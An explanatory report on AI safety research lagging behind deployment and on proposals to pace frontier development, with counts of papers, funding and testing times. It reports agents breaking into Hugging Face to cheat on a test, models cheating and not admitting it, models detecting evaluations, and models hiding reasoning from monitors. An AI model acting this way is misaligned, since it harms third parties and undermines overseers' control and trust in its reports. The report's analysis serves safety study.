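# Safety Research Lagging Behind AI Deployment, and Coordinated Slowdowns

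## What a safety lag and a slowdown are

A safety lag is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know about making them safe. A slowdown is any deliberate step that makes AI capabilities grow more slowly than they otherwise would. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies or governments take that step together, usually so that safety work can catch up. An open letter brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted development to go more slowly, while others rejected the idea.

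### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one when it came out in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described its gains in science, coding and cybersecurity as major. Legislators need a measure that is easier to apply than capability, and California's chose compute, meaning the chips and chip-hours that developers use to train, test and run models. The state's 2025 law SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes the original training run and any later modification, so developers cannot avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. However, compute only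 approximates capability, and the threshold in the statute stays fixed as the frontier advances.

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text and other data, such as the next word of a news story or the next line of a program. Later stages shape how the model behaves. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, for example by finding a training method that improves their programming. Safety research is meant to understand, test or reduce the harm they could do. One large branch is interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Some work falls between the two categories, since teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

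Alignment, a part of safety research, means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. An alignment failure made news in the summer of 2026. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had asked them to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the break-in an autonomous effort to score higher.

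Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. For example, an Anthropic engineer might use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to work on Anthropic's own software. External deployment is release to customers or the public, such as through a chatbot that people can use at home. Safeguards often differ between the two. Kwon and Casper note that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research, and that an internal system may have permission to launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. If so, a safety lag can begin before the public sees the model.

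Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. A model that writes training code for the next model is a modest example. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the process has begun across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named it as the main reason progress had sped up since about that summer. Journalists often use the term more strictly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, uses it to mean a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. Most proposals for a speed limit assume that AI already helps to build its successors, and aim to prevent it from doing so without human guidance.

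### Three meanings of "lag"

People who say that safety research lags may mean that too small a share of all effort goes to safety, that the absolute gap between the amount of safety work and all other work is too large, or that it takes too long to get a tested safeguard after a dangerous ability appears. These measures can move in opposite directions.

Safety's share of research can grow even as the gap between safety and other research widens. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3%) as safety research in 2019 and 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) in 2025. Safety's share grew about eighteenfold, but the gap between the number of safety papers and the number of other papers also grew fourfold, from 2,683 to 10,761.

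The arithmetic behind this is simple. If N is the number of all papers and s is safety's share, then

gap = N(1 − 2s).

While s is small, the gap grows almost in proportion to N. Between 2019 and 2025, the bracket shrank by about 12%, while N grew four and a half times. Safety papers would have had to make up 39% of all papers in 2025 to keep the gap at its 2019 size. In a fast-growing field, the gap will therefore widen almost regardless of what safety researchers do, so it is a poor measure of their progress. It also overstates the lead of capabilities research here, because the papers not counted as safety research include work on fairness and truthfulness.

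The share also has a weakness, because it depends on what people count. *Brainrot* (2026) covers those three conferences and the main ones on language processing, and uses a broader idea of safety. It gives about 9% for 2022 and 12% for 2025, compared with 1% and 6% in the LessWrong count. The first share grows by a third and the second to six times its starting level, which suggest rather different changes in the field's priorities.

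Neither measure shows whether anyone can control a particular model, though the time lag comes closer to doing so. For the kind of attack that hit Hugging Face, the lag began in the summer of 2026 at the latest. It had not ended by September, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios reported.

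A hypothetical case shows how the time lag can improve while some other measures get worse. Suppose a company needs a year to build and test a safeguard for each new dangerous ability. If one such ability appears every year, the company has one unsolved problem at a time. If AI-assisted research produces one every three months, it has four, even though its safety team works as fast as before. Suppose the company then doubles its safety staff, cutting the wait to eight months, but hires even more people to work on capabilities. The time lag has shrunk and safety's share of staff may have risen, but the gap in staff numbers has widened and the company has two or three unsolved problems at a time instead of the original one.

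A slowdown lengthens the time between new AI abilities, without necessarily moving any researchers into safety work. In the example, it would stretch the three months back towards a year.

### Pauses, pacing and delays

A pause is a temporary but complete stop to a defined kind of AI development. The best-known request for one, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) clarified that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. It also suggested training compute as the measure of "more powerful".

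Pacing means slowing capability gains without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. As Amodei uses the word, companies keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considers the slowdown worthwhile. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he expects progress to stay rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. That standard is hard to verify, because an outsider with enough access can tell whether a company has stopped a training run, but nobody can observe how fast the company would otherwise have progressed.

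In a delayed release, a company finishes a model but keeps it from customers for a while. Its staff may still use the model, including to build the next one, so the delay protects the public from misuse without necessarily slowing frontier development. A delayed training run takes effect earlier, because no one can use a model that does not exist yet, though researchers can still run smaller experiments in the meantime. People mix up the words "delay" and "pause". When Anthropic put off a pretraining run in November 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) called it a pause, while Amodei's own essay called it a delay and rejected pausing AI development.

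Any of these measures could come from one company, from a group of companies, from a state or from several states:

| | One company | Several companies | One state | Several states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops its own training above some level | Agree to stop together, as the 2023 letter asked | Passes a moratorium | Sign a treaty with a moratorium |
| Pacing | Adds safety work before each advance | Agree on limits to the rate of progress | Sets a legal speed limit | Accept the same speed limit |
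| Delayed release | Holds back a finished model | Let rivals review each new model first | Requires tests before release | Agree on common tests before release |
| Delayed training run | Moves its own start date | Agree on conditions for starting | Requires permission for large runs | Agree on a compute threshold for permission |

A single company can act immediately. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped training the model involved, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. The leading developers could in theory all slow down at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) put it, but competition discourages them. Companies that agree to slow down together can remove some of that pressure, but they risk breaking antitrust law. A state can bind companies that are unwilling to join an agreement, though it cannot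 alone bind developers in another country. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for the US government to force a pause, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### From the 2023 letter to the November 2026 essay

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published its letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

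On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies made a more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version had 1,171 signatories; Stan (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day, and Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed. The signatories warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Stan stressed, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

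Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September 2026, which also explains a change of mind. In 2023, Amodei writes, a slowdown made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that worries researchers, so researchers can learn something by spending time on them. Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack made the matter urgent for Amodei, who feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

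The argument about 2023 is persuasive for laboratory research on alignment. It is less persuasive for the letter signatories' other goals, which included shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators. None of these had to wait for models that could deceive people. The institute conceded in its FAQs that this work would take longer than six months.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

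1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee, a permanent place inside the company. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
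3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, China's above all, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps to the industry. The other two steps matter most. In the essay, Amodei writes of gaining "even an extra year or two" for alignment work, but also that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead China's, since otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. In the November passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. With a lead that short, the first two steps could at best gain about one year, the low end of what Amodei wants. Any more time would require an agreement with China or a longer lead.

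Support came the same day. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to Berkowitz. Altman followed, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Berkowitz found Musk's support surprising because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 letter. The endorsements were broad, and most committed the endorsers to little. The firmest commitment was OpenAI's promise to host embedded evaluators too.

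Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new laws, as Huamani reported. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise they would appear to be seeking rules that favour them.

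Anthropic took up part of that challenge on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. It also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and would try out a 14-day waiting period before using new frontier models for capabilities research. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the change of mind since 2023 extends only to pacing.

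The sequel relies on what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which a leading company behaves responsibly and its rivals follow. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives that admission heavy weight. He agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws, but he considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and doubts that its good example justifies speeding up the field.

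## How much safety research is being done

The case for pacing assumes that safety research has fallen behind and could catch up. Nobody publishes a full account of how much safety research there is. People have counted papers, staff, money and compute, but each count depends heavily on how safety is defined.

### Papers at the main conferences

The LessWrong count covers every paper that the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which came too late to include. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted the papers into four classes using only their titles and abstracts: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. Only the first class counts as safety.

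| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Other papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

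From 2019 to 2025, safety papers roughly doubled every year, while all other papers grew by about 27% a year. There were 299 other papers for each safety paper in 2019 and about 15 in 2025, but the difference between the two counts still grew every year. The 2026 totals are incomplete, but safety's 8.3% share so far is probably close to the full-year figure, because the share is similar at all three conferences.

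The rising share is evidence that researchers have turned towards safety, but nobody knows what share would be enough. The widening gap would not matter much if a few hundred good papers solved the problem. The timing of the growth is slightly better evidence of a lag. The biggest jump came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers nearly quadrupled. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably prompted that jump, in which case the effect took more than a year to appear at the conferences.

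The same language model sorted the 2,328 safety papers into 17 subfields. Nearly half concern interpretability (657) or alignment training (457). Another 298 are about adversarial robustness, or keeping a model reliable when someone feeds it inputs built to fool it. Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, accounts for 286. Far fewer papers cover the subjects closest to the Hugging Face break-in, with 53 on monitoring, 34 on scheming and deception, and 9 on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it tries to get around its safeguards.

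The figure for control probably overstates the neglect. The count excludes workshop papers, as well as the preprints, reports and blog posts in which safety researchers publish much of their work. The line between safety and neighbouring classes such as truthfulness is also blurry.

A further search of the full texts linked about 600 of the safety papers to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. It found such links for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. Even if the search missed some links, most of the growth has come from researchers outside the established safety organisations.

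### What companies and universities study

A different sample gives a higher share. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research. Their definition includes bias and product reliability, which the LessWrong count puts in other categories, so the two results are compatible.

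Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%), after adjusting for how many of each paper's authors came from each institution. They criticize the kind of safety research companies do, which concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias has become mostly academic.

A search of the sample's titles and abstracts measured how much research covered AI in everyday use. The search terms were tied to high-stakes settings and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright. Only 67 company papers (4%) matched, compared with 217 university papers (6%). Just six company papers dealt with behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. No paper in the sample covered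 addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers, and many of the papers that matched the keyword search were not about safety. Only 18% of those on finance were. The search also misses papers that describe the same risk in other words. However, the companies published 24 papers on hallucinations and similar errors, close to the universities' 28, even though the universities publish more than twice as much overall. Such errors put customers off, which may explain the companies' interest.

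Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic futures. Someone who takes those futures seriously would answer that safety research should be done before release. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this view, because OpenAI was still training the model involved, so studies of products on the market would have missed it. But no laboratory test reproduces months of companionship with a chatbot. Outside researchers need usage logs to study that, and the companies seldom share them.

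### Staff and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, another LessWrong post, roughly estimates that technical AI safety work grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 600 in September 2025, and non-technical work, which includes policy, from about 100 to 500. Technical staff therefore doubled over three years in which safety papers at the big conferences rose fifteenfold. Both figures can be right if most of the new papers come from academics who do some safety work but would not be counted as part of the safety field.

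Funding has grown faster than staff. The largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

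Committed funding takes time to become research. Resolution, a new alignment organisation, has to hire people before its $160 million can produce results, and the more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research covers two years. Other grants fund work other than safety research, such as the $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI's progress. Coefficient Giving writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so researchers may now be scarcer than money.

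For philanthropy as a whole, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are uncertain because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and many entries are best guesses. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of the AI grants it had been finalising in June. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $409 million rather than $351 million because it includes the whole of two funds with a wider remit. The list also leaves out government institutes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

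These amounts are small next to the industry's spending. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. All the philanthropic money on Manifund's list would pay for about two weeks of that. Much of the compute serves customers, so the comparison reflects the size of the business more than its research priorities. Philanthropic safety funding grew at about the same rate as OpenAI's compute spending, roughly tripling from 2025 to 2026, but the gap between them widened by tens of billions of dollars.

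### Compute inside the companies

Outsiders know least about how companies divide their compute, but Anthropic released some figures in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to track: how much AI research AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and where the compute goes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Research and development done by AI used about 12%.

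The 6% covers one week, which may not have been typical, and excludes the compute used to serve customers. Anthropic also decided which work counted as safety, though it plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures. The number may understate the effort, because some safety work uses little compute. A researcher can spend months designing a test or reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, for example.

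The compute available for safety research can grow quickly even if safety's share stays constant. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If research kept its share of the total and safety kept its 6%, Anthropic's safety researchers, like everyone else at the company, would have about four times as much compute a year later.

OpenAI once promised much more than 6%. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

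*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the final year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

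OpenAI later gave another account, saying that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company and that it was still keeping it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote there that it expected many teams to contribute. But in the same announcement, OpenAI set the compute aside for aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of existing models as additional. A pledge for all safety work is easier to keep than a pledge for superintelligence alignment alone, and only OpenAI's own records could show whether it kept either.

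The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of compute, set in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year after that, which is about how fast its compute spending has been growing lately, the entire four-year pledge would have equalled less than 1% of the company's compute by July 2026.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate of the extra compute its new monitoring uses. This figure is unrelated to the 20% pledge. The compute runs a safeguard, not research into better ones, although a company could easily present both as spending on safety.

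### What the counts leave out

Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset seems to lack OpenAI's full paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. That paper has about 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers they did count have 17,709 combined. Leaving it out lowers the paper count by only one, but anyone using the dataset to judge OpenAI's influence on safety research would miss much of that influence.

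The same paper is also hard to classify because its technique made models both better aligned and easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, ran into this problem when they tried to define the work that a limit on compute should restrict. They concluded that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to capture exactly the activities that improve capabilities. For their purpose, they would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than capabilities research as safety research. A company that wants to look responsible has the opposite incentive, so the share of a week's compute counted as safety research could vary considerably depending on who classifies the work.

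Secrecy also distorts the published record. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, used a language model to judge from titles alone which of the companies' publications were about safety. Commenters found two problems. The tool missed safety articles that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site, which makes safety's share look too small. But all of the companies leave most of their capabilities work on language models unpublished, which makes the share look too large. The second problem is probably bigger, and it may be growing. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

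Weighting papers by importance would help, but no one knows how to do it reliably. The LessWrong count reports that language models are poor judges of a paper's relevance to existential risk and that human judges sometimes contradict each other, so it does not score papers this way. Citations are easier to count, but they favor work that many people can build on, including people who want to make models more capable.

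### What researchers say is missing

Another way to look for a lag is to ask researchers what they still cannot do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) states that investments in AI capabilities "continue to outpace safety efforts" and that the science does not adequately cover some severe risks. The report followed a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes. It gives no figures comparing spending on capabilities and safety, and many of its contributors would benefit from larger research budgets, so its account of specific gaps is more useful.

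Several of them concern human control. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and Casper and Mindermann want methods for checking that the overseers are reliable. The LessWrong count found few conference papers in these areas.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models by the report's estimate, and users can remove most of their safeguards. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Researchers are still looking for a way to make a trained model forget such material so thoroughly that nobody can easily teach it back. If they need more than a year to find one, today's newest frontier abilities will probably reach open-weight models without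 that protection.

Several developers say their tests no longer rule out a high risk of misuse for biological weapons. Casper and Mindermann therefore call for more uplift studies, which measure how much more a would-be attacker could do with a model than without it. They also put more emphasis than in 2025 on preparing society for failures, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because incidents have kept increasing despite efforts to prevent them.

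More research would not close every gap. The report notes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. For child sexual abuse material, Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature. The field lacks common standards, safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and developers who adopt existing filters and detection tools.

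## Whether testing keeps up with new models

Every new model needs its own tests, because it may behave differently from its predecessor in ways its developers did not intend. If new models arrive faster than testers can evaluate them, a company must test each one less, release it later, or start using it before knowing much about it.

### From checkpoint to release

During training, developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and can test any of them. The usual path from a checkpoint to release has five parts, which often overlap:

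1. Capability tests measure what the model can do, above all things that would help an attacker, such as finding security flaws.
2. An alignment assessment examines how the model tends to behave, for example whether it cheats when a task is too hard.
3. Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it.
4. Outside testers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the non-profit METR, try their own methods.
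5. The company publishes the results in a report, usually under the name "system card".

Outside testers usually have the least time, because they tend to get a nearly finished model only days or weeks before its release. The company can start using the model internally well before that, and a model that stays inside the company may never go through the last two steps. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Tests tied to a release date would not have covered that prototype.

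METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned of this a year and a half earlier. It argued that internal use could already do unacceptable harm, that thieves could steal an unreleased model, and that companies should therefore test for dangerous abilities earlier in development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) similarly states that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. Holding back a release does not solve this. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written when Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months, warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use.

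Testing is itself an early and risky form of internal use. To find out what a model can do, testers often switch off safeguards that customers' versions have, so they are using the model when they know least about it and it has the fewest restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing models this way when the models broke into other organisations' systems.

### How long outside testers get

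Companies do not have to say how long outsiders tested a model, but some do. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. These are the main entries since 2024:

| Model | Release | Tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release |
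| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
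| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. Of the six models in the table that came out after the code, only GPT-5 may have met that standard. METR got its first GPT-5 checkpoint exactly four weeks before the release and spent three of those weeks testing.

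GPT-5 had more testing time than most of the models before it, so the figures do not show a steady decline. They may also not be typical, because many companies publish no testing times. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, provides better evidence that time was too short. It received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long.

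Short testing periods are a bigger problem when tasks take longer. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude models broke into outside systems each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a test takes 34 hours, a team with three days can run it only twice, with one chance to change it in between. Extra computers let the team run more tests at once, but it still has to wait for the results of one round before using them to design the next.

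Some safety reports have also come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, telling TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ran the tests.

### How fast a test wears out

The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly models' scores on a benchmark can rise. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz reported that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

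Tests of dangerous abilities can lose their usefulness in the same way as ARC-AGI-3, which does not measure danger. While a model fails such a test, its developer can argue that it is too weak to do much harm. Once the model passes, the developer needs a harder test or has to show that the safeguards work, which is more difficult. Several developers have already reached that point with tests of abilities related to biological weapons.

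The gap of almost 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is a separate problem, because a tester with only the standard setup could conclude that a model lacks an ability that a more determined user would find.

Cheating distorts results in the other direction by making models look more skilled than they are. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it afterwards. AISI treats its count as a lower bound because the monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some.

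OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. A model that considers this may still behave as it would elsewhere, but testers can no longer assume it will. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, warned in February that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release for this reason.

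### Monitoring models in use

If tests before release leave doubts about a model, a company can monitor it as it works. The usual monitor is another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought"), or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) finds that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take six minutes. When researchers ask them to, newer models are also better at leaving particular thoughts out of their written reasoning and at evading a monitor that sees only their actions.

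In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might get worse. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these changes have come faster than they anticipated.

These experiments measured what models can do when told to, and AISI has no figures on how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. The escape tests used a version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards, and even that version refused in most runs. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

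OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining (those that predict text better) can do more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence on perplexity.

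If this explanation is right, developers weaken their monitors as a side effect of ordinary progress. To avoid this, they would have to give up some improvements or find another way to monitor their models. OpenAI cautions that both of its measures are imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. A model that can reason silently also does less harm if it has little tendency to misbehave, and Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor.

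### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face attack began as a problem in training. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between them to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents caused an outage, and the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the earlier activity was. They fixed the immediate security problems and let the tests resume. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 10 July, and were exposed only when an alert was raised on 19 July, 54 days after the first internet access.

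The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took a limited amount of private data and credentials. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal.

Most of the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. OpenAI also blames its training, which had rewarded some cheating, and the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

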